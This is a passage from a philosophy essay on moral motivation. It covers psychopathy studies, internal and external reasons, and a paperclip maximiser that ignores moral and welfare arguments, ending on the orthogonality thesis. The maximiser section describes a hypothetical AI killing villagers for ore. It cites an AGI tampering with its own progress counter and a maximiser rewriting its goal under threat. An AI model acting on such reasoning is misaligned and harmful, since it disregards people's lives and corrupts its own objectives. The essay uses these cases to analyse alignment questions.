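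This surely describes some amoralists, but not all. As Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), we can imagine someone who recognises certain demands as moral, not merely conventional, and remains unmoved. Suppose everyone else in Victor's village thinks that tormenting dogs is harmless fun. Victor has thought about it more carefully than they have and concludes that it's wrong, but he does it anyway. He can't be using "wrong" to report what other people think, since he disagrees with them.

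An internalist could say that Victor is reporting what some other group would think, or that he is confused about the word "wrong". But if he can apply the word to new cases, give good arguments and correct other people's mistakes, the only evidence of confusion is that he doesn't care. Treating his indifference as decisive assumes internalism is true.

Some evidence suggests that internalism, the view that judging an act wrong must motivate, matches how ordinary speakers think. Jesse Prinz cites an experiment about two marijuana smokers. One says that smoking marijuana is wrong, but feels no guilt and doesn't mind when others do it. The other says there's nothing wrong with it, but feels guilty and disapproves of other smokers. Most participants thought that the first smoker didn't really believe it was wrong and that the second one did. But people often lie or deceive themselves about their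 moral views, so the participants may have trusted the smokers' feelings more than their words. In that case, feelings could be good evidence of what someone believes without being part of the belief.

A harder case for internalists is a person who used to care, such as a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to help, but still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and it would be odd to say that "ought" changed its meaning for her the day she stopped.

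Cases like this have led some philosophers to deferred internalism, which requires only that a moral judgment either motivates the person who makes it or is suitably connected to other moral judgments that do motivate. The connected judgments might be the aid worker's own earlier ones or, on some versions, those of other people in her community. This view handles her case well and may be true. But it allows Anna to fully convince Victor that he is doing wrong without giving him any motive to stop, as long as his neighbours tend to act on their moral judgments.

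Externalists must still explain why moral judgments motivate people so reliably. Brink says that this motivation depends on people's attitudes and desires, which may be very widely shared. If Hume was right that sympathy is a deep part of human nature, then most people will have some desire to do what they think morality requires, though nothing guarantees that everyone will. Railton points to people's concern to justify their conduct from an impartial standpoint. He also thinks that if we want people to take morality seriously, we should ask how to change the way we live so that behaving morally more often serves people's actual ends.

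### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths look like real amoralists, so both sides have taken an interest in them. Researchers usually identify them with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which scores people on 20 items such as lack of remorse and impulsive behaviour. The maximum score is 40, and *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* reports that Hare's own threshold for psychopathy is 30. Psychopaths count against internalism if they judge acts wrong just as other people do but feel nothing, though not if they can't make moral judgments properly.

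The classic experiment supports the internalist. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychopaths as "legally categorized with Psychopathic Disorder". Blair used a test designed for children, which asks whether an act would still be wrong if somebody in authority allowed it. Most people say that hitting another child would still be wrong but that talking in class would be fine. This makes the rule against hitting moral and the rule against talking conventional. Blair's psychopaths mostly failed to draw this distinction.

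The psychopaths said that hitting and talking in class would both be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. This was surprising because someone without a moral sense might be expected to think both wrong only because a teacher forbids them. Perhaps the psychopaths couldn't tell the difference between the two kinds of wrong, or perhaps, as men locked up in a secure hospital, they wanted to sound as law-abiding as possible.

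Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to pretend. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and told them that half of the listed acts were moral violations, so anyone who called every act immoral would get half of them wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

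Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new format, by telling people how many acts belong in each category, helped them work out how *others* use the categories. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, though the part of the psychopathy score that measures shallow emotion did predict worse performance. Levy's objection is close to Hare's point about inverted commas. A clever prisoner could sort the list correctly in the same way the archaeologist sorts rooms into holy and ordinary ones.

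Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, used dilemmas instead of rules, giving 21 to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. Some dilemmas involved harming a person directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. Others involved less personal harm, such as flipping a switch that diverts the trolley toward one person. All the groups were more willing to flip switches than to push people, and the psychopaths' answers didn't differ significantly from anyone else's.

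The study provides only thin evidence for the claim in its title, which is almost exactly what an externalist hopes to find. The researchers counted anyone who scored 26 or more as a psychopath, although Hare's cutoff is 30. With 14 psychopaths and 35 healthy men, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. For each dilemma, they asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether the act would be wrong, so Victor could answer yes and still think it wrong.

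That difference in wording seems to matter. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, studied 102 French university students. Students with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. An externalist would expect this, though the participants were students with higher or lower scores on a questionnaire, and their choices were imaginary. A newer study of unmedicated forensic patients, described in PsyPost's *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths*, again confused the two questions by using "Would you…?" to measure whether the patients thought an act permissible.

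*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas like the footbridge. In others, people ranked reasons for and against an act such as stealing a drug to save one's wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the ranking of reasons, which wasn't statistically significant. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones only 0.03, so the overall figure may be too high.

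These numbers count against the popular idea that psychopaths are morally blind, but they measure moral understanding only indirectly. Marshall and colleagues excluded tests like Blair's, and they counted willingness to kill one person to save five as a sign of unusual moral judgment, though many moral philosophers would make that choice after careful thought. In a separate analysis of 4,294 people, those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm when asked what matters to their moral judgments (r = −0.26).

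Other work also suggests that some of psychopathic people's own moral views are different. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that people with high and low psychopathy scores agreed about physically hurting someone to achieve a goal. But the high scorers thought that frightening someone with a threat was no worse than doing something that neither frightened nor hurt anybody. A man who feels no reluctance to make threats because he sees nothing wrong with them is giving Victor's first kind of shrug. He grants the facts but denies that they make the act wrong, so he isn't an amoralist.

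Researchers have more recently tried to separate knowing society's standards from sharing them. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people merely misunderstood society's rules, psychopathy scores should relate to answers in the same way in both groups. The results suggested that differences in understanding and in personal standards both play a part. Psychopathy may also not be a single trait, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that different components of it predict opposite moral decisions.

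These studies don't settle the dispute between internalists and externalists. Internalism requires only *some* motive, and none of the studies checked whether people who sincerely judged an act wrong felt no reluctance at all. Cima and colleagues found that a stressful task did not raise the stress hormone cortisol in the psychopaths they tested, but the task had nothing to do with wrongdoing. An offender whose faint reluctance is outweighed by a strong desire looks the same to an observer as one who never felt any reluctance.

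Better experiments would help with that, but both sides could explain almost any result. If psychopaths turned out to judge acts differently from everyone else, internalists could say that psychopaths lack moral concepts. If not, internalists could say that psychopaths use moral words in inverted commas, or that internalism applies only to people with normal psychology. Externalists could accept that every living psychopath is slightly moved by his moral judgments and call this a fact about human beings, since the disagreement is about whether it is *possible* to judge an act wrong without being moved at all. Philosophers have had much the same argument about patients with certain brain injuries, who seem to judge normally but behave badly.

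The studies are more useful for working out what would change a human audience's behaviour. Many of the offenders could already say which acts were wrong about as well as people who had never committed a crime. An argument that got them to say it again would be unlikely to stop them from offending, whether they meant it or were only repeating what others think.

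## Reasons for people who have no desire to act on them

Suppose Anna has tried every argument she knows and given up on persuading Victor, who has gone back to hurting the dog. She may still think that the dog's pain gives him a reason to stop, and that he is making a mistake by ignoring it. If she is right, he can be wrong about what to do in the way that Gosse was wrong about fossils, even if nobody could ever persuade him. If she is wrong, she can still call him cruel and take the dog away, but she can't say that he has overlooked a reason to stop.

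### Hume's scratched finger

The classic argument that Victor has missed nothing comes from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume claims that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on your finger, or to choose your own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease.

Hume argues that something can conflict with reason only if it represents the world falsely. Beliefs can do this, but passions, which for Hume include desires as well as emotions, don't represent anything. He writes that his anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or his being over five feet tall does. A passion therefore counts as unreasonable only when a mistaken belief accompanies it, as when a man fears something that doesn't exist or chooses a means that won't get him what he wants. Even then, Hume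 thinks the belief is the unreasonable part, and correcting it usually removes the passion too. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it once you convince him that it isn't.

By this standard Victor isn't being unreasonable, since he has no false beliefs about the dog.

Hume also argues that people find this hard to accept because some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reasoning. If he is right, Anna may feel a quiet benevolence toward the dog and mistake it for a rational judgment against Victor.

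Hume's comparison of anger with height is a bad one, because Anna's anger with Victor is about the dog, while height isn't about anything. But his argument doesn't depend on the comparison. Desires and beliefs differ in their direction of fit, so a desire can be about the dog without being true or false.

A better objection is that Hume may use "reason" to mean the mental abilities that lead us to true beliefs, as Derek Parfit suggests in *Responses* (2017). If so, Hume's claim may be only that preferences can't be false, which anyone can accept. Parfit, who spent much of his career defending objective reasons, points out that Hume criticised preferences elsewhere. Hume complained that people desire things according to their situation more than their "intrinsic value", and he blamed our most fatal errors on our tendency to prefer lesser but nearer goods. If Parfit reads him correctly, Hume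 could consistently have thought that we have a very good reason to put up with a scratch to prevent the end of the world.

### Gin, petrol and the army

In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Bernard Williams asked whether someone can have a reason to do something if nothing he cares about would lead him to do it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts him with Kant, who thought that knowing an act is right gives you a reason to do it, whatever you desire. Williams held that reason can motivate people only through something that already motivates them.

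Williams held that all reasons are what he called internal, meaning that they depend on what you already care about or could come to care about by sound deliberation. An external reason wouldn't depend on either. His view differs from motivational internalism, which concerns people who have already judged an act wrong. Williams's view applies to Victor even if Victor never makes a moral judgment.

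Williams's first example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. His desire and his belief explain why he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, but Williams thought the man has no reason to drink it and only falsely believes that he has one. People can also have reasons they don't know about, such as this man's reason to put the bottle down.

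Williams thought that you have a reason to do something only if deliberation could lead you to it from your present motives, once your false beliefs were corrected. These motives include loyalties, long-term projects and moral commitments as well as appetites. Deliberation can involve much more than finding means to an end. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to work out what would count as one. Someone who imagines a plan vividly may stop wanting to carry it out, so feeling like doing something doesn't guarantee that you have a reason to do it.

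If Victor is devoted to his own old spaniel and has never connected the two animals, he may have an internal reason to stop, and Anna can help him see it. But he may have no such attachment.

Williams's other example comes from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insists that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and the family's honour depends on it. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. His relatives wouldn't withdraw their claim if they learned this, so they must think that he has an external reason. Williams argued that they can't be right:

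1. If the family's history is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason. It would then help to explain why he enlisted.
2. The history can't explain this by itself, since he has always known about it and it has never moved him.
3. His coming to *believe* that it is a reason could explain it, because a man with that belief might well enlist.
4. But if he is to discover a reason that he had all along, he must acquire the belief, and the motive that comes with it, by deliberating correctly.
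5. Deliberation can produce a new motive only from motives he already has, and none of Owen's would lead him to the army.
6. So he can't discover an external reason to enlist, and he doesn't have one.

Owen is a convenient example for Williams because most readers side with Owen. A realist can agree that he has no reason to enlist, since their ancestors' occupation doesn't give *anyone* a reason to join an army. It is much harder to accept that he has no reason to act if we replace the family's honour with the dog's pain.

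In "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995), John McDowell objected to step 4. He argued that a person could come to see a reason through something more like a conversion than deliberation. Suppose Victor works at a kennel for a year and comes out unable to hurt a dog. No argument persuaded him, but he may now appreciate something that was true all along. Williams could reply that people can be converted to very different views. Owen might come out of a year in barracks thrilled by the glory of war, and that wouldn't show that he now saw clearly. Williams would be right that a conversion doesn't prove its own correctness, but he needed to show that there was nothing for Victor to get right, and his argument doesn't do that without step 4.

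In *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, Wilson (2016) defends Williams with some adjustments, and treats Williams's views about reasons as the key to his criticisms of moral theory. If your reasons depend on what you care about, no theory can give everyone the same list of reasons.

### Facts that count in favour of acts

Realists about reasons think that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, and that it can count in favour whether or not the agent cares about it. T. M. Scanlon, who helped to popularise this way of talking in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), later represented being a reason as a relation with four places:

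*R(p, x, c, a)*

A fact *p* can be a reason for a person *x*, in circumstances *c*, to do an action *a*. For example, the fact that a dog is in pain is a reason for Victor, who is tormenting it, to stop. Desires can be part of the circumstances, so you may have no reason to go to the opera if you hate it. But having a reason doesn't require any particular desire.

Parfit (1984) supports this view in *Reasons and Persons* by looking at the reasons people ordinarily give. If you help someone, your reason is usually that she needs help, not that you want to help her. He admits that a reason can depend on a desire even when the desire isn't itself the reason. For example, the fact that a book explains the causes of the First World War gives you no reason to read it if you don't want to know them. He then asks whether your reason to help someone in need would also disappear if you didn't care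 about her. He left this open in 1984, but in *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that reasons don't come from desires.

Parfit also distinguishes explanatory reasons from good ones, which weakens step 1 of Williams's argument. The man's belief that the bottle held gin explains why he drank from it. The fact that it held petrol was a good reason not to, but it couldn't influence him until he found out. So a fact can be a reason for someone who is unable to act on it.

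Williams accepted that someone who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason not to drink it. A realist can ask why a false belief doesn't remove a person's reason if the lack of a desire does. Williams answered in "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989) that anyone who deliberates already wants to get the facts right, whereas not everyone wants to be moral. This is true of nearly all actual people, but it justifies treating the two cases differently only if reasons have to come from what people want, which the realist denies.

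If Victor does have a reason to stop, Anna won't find his mistake by checking his logic, because he hasn't contradicted himself. Scanlon called people irrational only when they fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons. Victor doesn't judge the dog's pain to be a reason, so he is wrong but not irrational in Scanlon's sense. A mind that reasons consistently and pursues its ends effectively could make the same mistake forever. Realists can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky argues about minds that reject arguments.

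Philosophers who believe that some reasons don't depend on our desires still need to give grounds for that belief. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch starts from the difference between picking one of two identical boxes of cereal and deciding whether to leave your job, when you seem to be trying to find the right answer. He thinks we can't deliberate in this way without assuming that there are facts about what we have reason to do. He adds that we may believe in whatever deliberation requires, much as physicists believe in electrons because they need them in explanations. But someone who is deciding whether to leave her job may be trying to work out what *she* cares about most. She could easily get that wrong, so Williams, who thinks our reasons depend on our desires, can also explain why her decision feels like a search for an answer.

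### Indifference to future Tuesdays

A fairer test is a clear-headed person who lacks a desire that almost everyone has. Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons*, is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will be far worse, that he will feel it himself, and that the day's name is only a convention. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

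Parfit thinks this man is irrational, because the fact that the agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He sees nothing irrational in other odd preferences, such as loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk, and he calls a desire for parsley on the moon "an excellent whim". He thinks even choosing the worse of two pains can be sensible, for instance as a penance. But he objects to concern that drops at an arbitrary line. He describes a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away, and so would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time. Another man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his house but won't help those a quarter of a mile further out.

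A follower of Hume might say that nobody would have such preferences after thinking clearly about the facts. Parfit replies that this is hard to predict, and that a theory of rationality ought to explain what is wrong with a preference even if nobody has it. If the Humean defines clear thinking in a way that excludes the preference, he concedes that it is irrational in itself.

Sharon Street accepts the conclusion that Parfit finds absurd. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), she argues that reasons depend on a person's own evaluative attitudes, so someone whose attitudes are fully coherent and rest on no factual errors isn't making a mistake, however strange those attitudes are. She thinks such people seem irrational to us largely because we don't imagine them in enough detail. Richard Chappell's blog post "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) describes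 two ways she fills in that detail.

In the version closest to Parfit's, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he makes sure Tuesday will be agonising, and on Tuesday he does everything he can to escape. It is almost as if somebody else takes over his body once a week. We may then be uneasy because the Monday man is *wronging* the Tuesday man, which wouldn't show that his preferences are irrational.

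In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. He feels pain on Tuesdays but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals, so he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. He is therefore sensible to schedule an operation for a Tuesday, when the pain won't bother him.

Chappell thinks Indy is the wrong man to ask about. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preferences may therefore have to do with how pain feels, and not with the day at all. To separate the two, Chappell offers him a choice:

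- On Tuesday, a machine gives him the complete experience of intense suffering. It can make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he doesn't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays, so he doesn't have Future Tuesday Indifference. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer resembles the sensible monk, and Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

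This is a good reply to the story about Indy, but it doesn't refute Street's theory. She can say that a man who picks the worse experience because of the name of the day is extremely peculiar but not mistaken. Chappell's only answer is the intuition that the man is irrational. Parfit would be willing to rely on such an intuition. In *Responses*, he compares the most basic truths about reasons to the truth that two plus two is four, which we may also be unable to explain further. He is answering Julia Driver, who thinks that if nothing explains why pain is bad, calling it bad is somewhat arbitrary. Driver defends a theory related to Street's, and Parfit admits that he never examined theories of that kind, partly because he knew too little about them.

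A desire-based theory can also reach Parfit's verdict on the Tuesday man. Parfit's later "Agony Argument" has two premises: we all have reasons now to avoid future agony, and theories that derive reasons from desires can't account for them. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel (2011) accepts the first premise but rejects the second. A desire-based theory can say that the man will have a reason to escape the pain on Tuesday, since he will desperately want to. It can add that if you will have a reason to get something later, you have a reason now to help bring it about, so the man should choose the pain on Wednesday, whatever he wants today. Other desire-based theories can adopt this principle, but Williams couldn't simply add it to his, because his account starts from the motives a person has now.

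### The coherent Caligula

Sobel's solution works because the Tuesday man will eventually hate the pain himself, so it doesn't help when someone else feels the pain. In a 1999 article on Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who, unlike the Roman emperor, is perfectly coherent. His only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He can know exactly what he is doing to them, and more reflection wouldn't change his mind.

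On Williams's view, this Caligula has no reason to spare anyone for the victim's own sake. He might have a reason to let a prisoner rest if that would allow him to torture the man for longer. Street accepts that he isn't making a mistake. She can still say that most of us have reason to lock him up, because our reasons depend on our own attitudes and most of us care enough about his victims.

Parfit's objection to arbitrary distinctions doesn't easily apply to Caligula, who treats all his victims alike, regardless of the day or where they live. He exempts himself, but so does an ordinary egoist, and in *Reasons and Persons* Parfit thought that having no concern for others was deplorable but perhaps not irrational. Parfit also held there that it is irrational to want something worth avoiding. This would make Caligula irrational only if other people's agony were worth avoiding from his point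 of view as well as theirs, which Street would deny. So even if Parfit is right about the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, it doesn't follow that Caligula has a reason to stop.

A defender of Street can also explain why we find it natural to think that Caligula is confused. Cruel people in real life usually are. They tell themselves that their victims deserve it, or they want people to love them and can't understand why nobody does. When we try to imagine a cruel man without any such confusion, we may still imagine him as confused without noticing.

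Realists can answer by removing sources of confusion from the example, specifying that Caligula doesn't think his victims deserve to suffer and doesn't want anyone's love. Many people will still feel that he fails to see that agony is a reason not to cause it, even though he knows everything else about agony. Street would say that this remaining judgment expresses our own horror of suffering. Both explanations fit the fact that we make the judgment, so the example can't decide between them. The two sides don't disagree about whether Caligula's outlook is coherent, since realists never claimed that he contradicts himself.

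### Why Caligula should care

Suppose Anna convinces Caligula that realism is true, and he replies, "I agree that their agony is a reason for me to stop. I just don't care about reasons." Enoch should find this uncomfortable, because in his shmagency objection he asked why anybody should care about the rules of agency.

The realist can reply that the question is ambiguous. If Caligula wants to know what reason he has to care, Anna has already told him that the reason is his victims' agony. Asking for a further reason to respond to reasons is like asking for evidence that we should pay attention to evidence. If he wants to know what would *make* him care, the answer may be that nothing would. The realist's theory is about what Caligula ought to care about and does not predict whether he will care about it.

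This reply is fair, but it leaves something unexplained. Clarke-Doane (2026) points out in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that conclusions about what we should do, unlike conclusions in science, ideally lead to action. Suppose Caligula calls a fact a "schmeason" for an act when it shows that the act will hurt somebody. He can be as accurate about schmeasons as Anna is about reasons, and he can admit that schmeasons aren't reasons. He still has to decide which to act on. Anna can tell him that reasons are what *really* count in favour of acts, but he has already agreed to that. A realist has to hold that this fact bears on his decision in a way that no fact about schmeasons could, and it is very hard to explain how without repeating the word "reason".

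Williams avoids this problem. An internal reason comes from the agent's own motives, which explains why it should matter to him, and if Anna finds one for Victor, she has some chance of changing what he does. But Williams has to accept that more callous people have fewer reasons to be kind. On his view, a torturer has a reason to stop if he feels a little pity, but not if he feels none.

Williams thought we could still criticize such people. He imagined a husband who treats his wife badly and doesn't see why he should be nicer to her. In Williams's view, we can call him selfish and brutal and say it would be much better if he changed, but we can't truthfully say he has a reason to change if nothing in his motives would lead him to. Scanlon replied that these criticisms already imply that he has a reason. To call the husband inconsiderate is to say that his wife's feelings ought to matter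 to him and don't. Williams could answer that "inconsiderate" describes how the man behaves, without implying that he has a reason to behave differently. They might then agree about what the husband is like, and even about what his friends should say to him, while still disagreeing about whether he has a reason to change.

Williams suggested that blame sometimes works by giving people a reason they didn't have before. The husband may not care about his wife's feelings but may care whether his friends respect him, and once they make it clear that they don't, he has an internal reason to treat her better. The same thing could happen to Victor if he looked up to Anna. It wouldn't work on Caligula, who wants people's respect, if at all, only to get close enough to hurt them.

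## Why a paperclip maximiser is moved by neither moral nor welfare arguments

Gibbard's Caligula cares what happens to other people, since he wants them to suffer. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care about people at all. It is an imagined, highly intelligent agent whose only terminal goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Its outlook is easier to describe than Caligula's, which is hard to imagine in detail.

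### How it chooses

For each act *a* that it could perform, the maximiser works out which outcomes *s* might follow. It multiplies the number of paperclips in each outcome, *N(s)*, by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

*E(a)* = Σ *P(s | a)* × *N(s)*

It then performs the act with the highest total. It has no other motives.

Suppose it wants the iron ore under a village of 200 people. It could clear the village, killing everyone, and dig straight down. That gives it a 90% chance of 1.1 million paperclips and a 10% chance of only 100,000, so the expected number is

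0.9 × 1,100,000 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 1,000,000

The maximiser could also tunnel in from the side, which would hurt nobody and would yield either 900,000 or 700,000 paperclips with equal probability. The expected yield from tunnelling is 800,000 paperclips, which is lower than the expected yield from clearing the village, so the maximiser will clear the village.

Anna gets to speak first. She gives the best argument anyone has ever made that killing the villagers is wrong, and the maximiser follows every step. Its credence, or degree of belief, that killing them is wrong rises from 10% to 95%. If *W* stands for "killing them is wrong", the calculation for clearing the village becomes

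0.95 × *E*(clear | *W*) + 0.05 × *E*(clear | not *W*) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

A paperclip maximiser can make a million paperclips from ore it reaches by clearing a village and killing the people there, or 800,000 by tunnelling instead. Those totals don't depend on whether the killing is wrong, so the maximiser clears the village however confident it is that the killing is wrong.

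A moral argument could change what the maximiser does if it also contained information about paperclips. If Anna convinced the maximiser that God forbids killing and melts the paperclips of killers, it would tunnel. But it would do so only to protect its paperclips, and it would obey a rule against wearing hats in the mine just as readily if the penalty were the same.

Unlike the mind with the trapdoor, the maximiser has no device that interrupts its reasoning, and it is a rational agent by the definition used so far. If such an agent is possible, then showing that an act is wrong isn't enough to stop every rational agent from doing it.

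The maximiser destroys the village whether or not Anna has changed its belief about the killing. Whether she has changed it depends on motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation not to do it. If internalism is true, an agent that is motivated only to make paperclips can't sincerely judge the killing wrong, and Anna has taught it only to predict what people call wrong. If externalism is true, the maximiser may agree with her completely.

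Gewirth and Korsgaard would look for a contradiction in how the maximiser regards itself. But it values its freedom and its existence only as means of making paperclips, and it would let itself be turned into the last few thousand of them. Korsgaard might say that the maximiser doesn't really act. It would then be a shmagent, something that behaves like an agent without meeting her standard for agency, and it could still mine metal for paperclips.

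### Pills that promise happiness

A welfare argument appeals to the happiness or suffering of the listener or of other people. The villagers' suffering doesn't change how much ore is in the ground, so describing it to the maximiser fails for the same reason as Anna's moral argument. An appeal to the maximiser's own happiness also fails, because its only goal is to make paperclips.

Suppose the maximiser can feel happiness, although nothing in its definition requires this. Anna offers it a pill that would make it blissfully happy for as long as it exists. The bliss would distract it slightly, cutting its expected output from 1.0 million paperclips to 0.9 million. The maximiser refuses the pill because it would make fewer paperclips. If the pill had no effect on output, the maximiser would be indifferent to taking it. If bliss made it work faster, it would take the pill, but only to make more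 paperclips.

A pill that made a paperclip maximiser *believe* there were trillions of paperclips wouldn't tempt it either. It judges the pill by its current beliefs, so it expects the pill to produce a delusion and no paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that tampers with the internal counter measuring its progress. They think such a machine would have wanted a high number on the counter all along, and we would have been mistaken about its goal.

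The maximiser's refusal of bliss need not mean that it has overlooked what is good for it, because people would refuse similar offers. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us from caring about babies and might make us enjoy killing them. She thinks that people with a moral sense would turn it down even for a reward and with no risk of consequences. They would judge the pill by what they care about now, as the maximiser judges bliss.

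A human psychopath may be easier to persuade than a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, imagines three people who find a pie, one of them a psychopath who insists on having all of it. We may only be able to tell him that fairness means a third each, whatever he thinks. But Yudkowsky wonders whether you could persuade him that a pill to make him more human would also make him happier. If he took it, ordinary moral arguments might begin to work on him.

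Anna could argue that the pill would make Victor happier, since he presumably wants to be happy. He might answer that it would spoil his fun with the dog and leave him with years of guilt, and he could be right. Yudkowsky offers the idea only as a "maybe", and he leaves open whether we could justifiably force a psychopath to swallow the pill. Still, Anna and Victor can sensibly discuss whether it would make him happier, and the answer matters to him. A maximiser would make fewer paperclips if it became more human, and it wants nothing else that Anna could appeal to.

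### Threats and trades

Miller and colleagues ask what you could say to a powerful maximiser that was about to turn your atoms into paperclips. If it had made a mistake in its mathematics, you could point that out. Otherwise you would need to give it a reason to think that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

The villagers could provide one. They might convince the maximiser that if it clears the village, their allies will have a 30% chance of destroying everything it makes there. Or they might offer to make 300,000 paperclips for it if it tunnels. Here are the expected numbers of paperclips in each case:

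| What the maximiser learns | Clear the village | Tunnel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.0 million | 0.8 million | Clear |
| Killing the villagers is wrong | 1.0 million | 0.8 million | Clear |
| The villagers would suffer terribly | 1.0 million | 0.8 million | Clear |
| Their allies may destroy its output | 0.7 million | 0.8 million | Tunnel |
| They will make paperclips if spared | 1.0 million | 1.1 million | Tunnel |

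A large enough bribe could even make the maximiser give up its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a maximiser captured by a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the same goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its own goal.

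Häggström notes that this works under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under a newer one, functional decision theory, which its supporters designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail. But under all three, the maximiser's reason for agreeing or refusing has nothing to do with the value of ecosystems.

That is why threats and trades aren't moral arguments. The captor could have used the same heap to make the maximiser destroy ecosystems, and the villagers' allies could have used their threat to make it clear the next village. An argument that killing is wrong can't be used to promote killing in the same way, because it is about what is wrong with killing. The villagers' bargain also protects them only while sparing them yields more paperclips than killing them, and the maximiser will recalculate once they have delivered the 300,000 paperclips.

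### The orthogonality thesis

All of this assumes that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any terminal goal. This contradicts the view that anything clever enough to run a mine, predict human allies and negotiate would also be too clever to care only about paperclips. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis, goals on the other, and a possible agent at nearly every point.

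Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows that a few combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible or may not last. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

Part of his case is that our experience of minds is misleading. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably share some of our concerns, such as food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved. Somebody could build an artificial mind that cares about none of these and spends its time counting the grains of sand on a beach.

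A simple machine from *The Meaning of Right* shows that a goal can change while the method of planning stays the same. The machine saves children. It searches forward from the acts it can perform, marking each situation it could reach, and backward from situations in which a child lives, marking each one that leads there. When the two sets of marks meet, it has a plan and carries it out. If an engineer made the backward search start from situations with many paperclips, the machine would plan equally well for those. A much more intelligent machine would have a better picture of the world and better ways of searching, but it isn't obvious why those improvements would change where the search starts.

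Bostrom also gets support from the Humean theory of motivation. If that theory is right, an intelligent agent could learn every truth there is and still lack the desire to act on some of them. But his thesis doesn't depend on Hume. He gives three ways it could survive even if some beliefs do motivate on their own:

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever those beliefs made it want.
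- It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.
- Its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing like our beliefs and desires, and it might still steer the world toward a goal.

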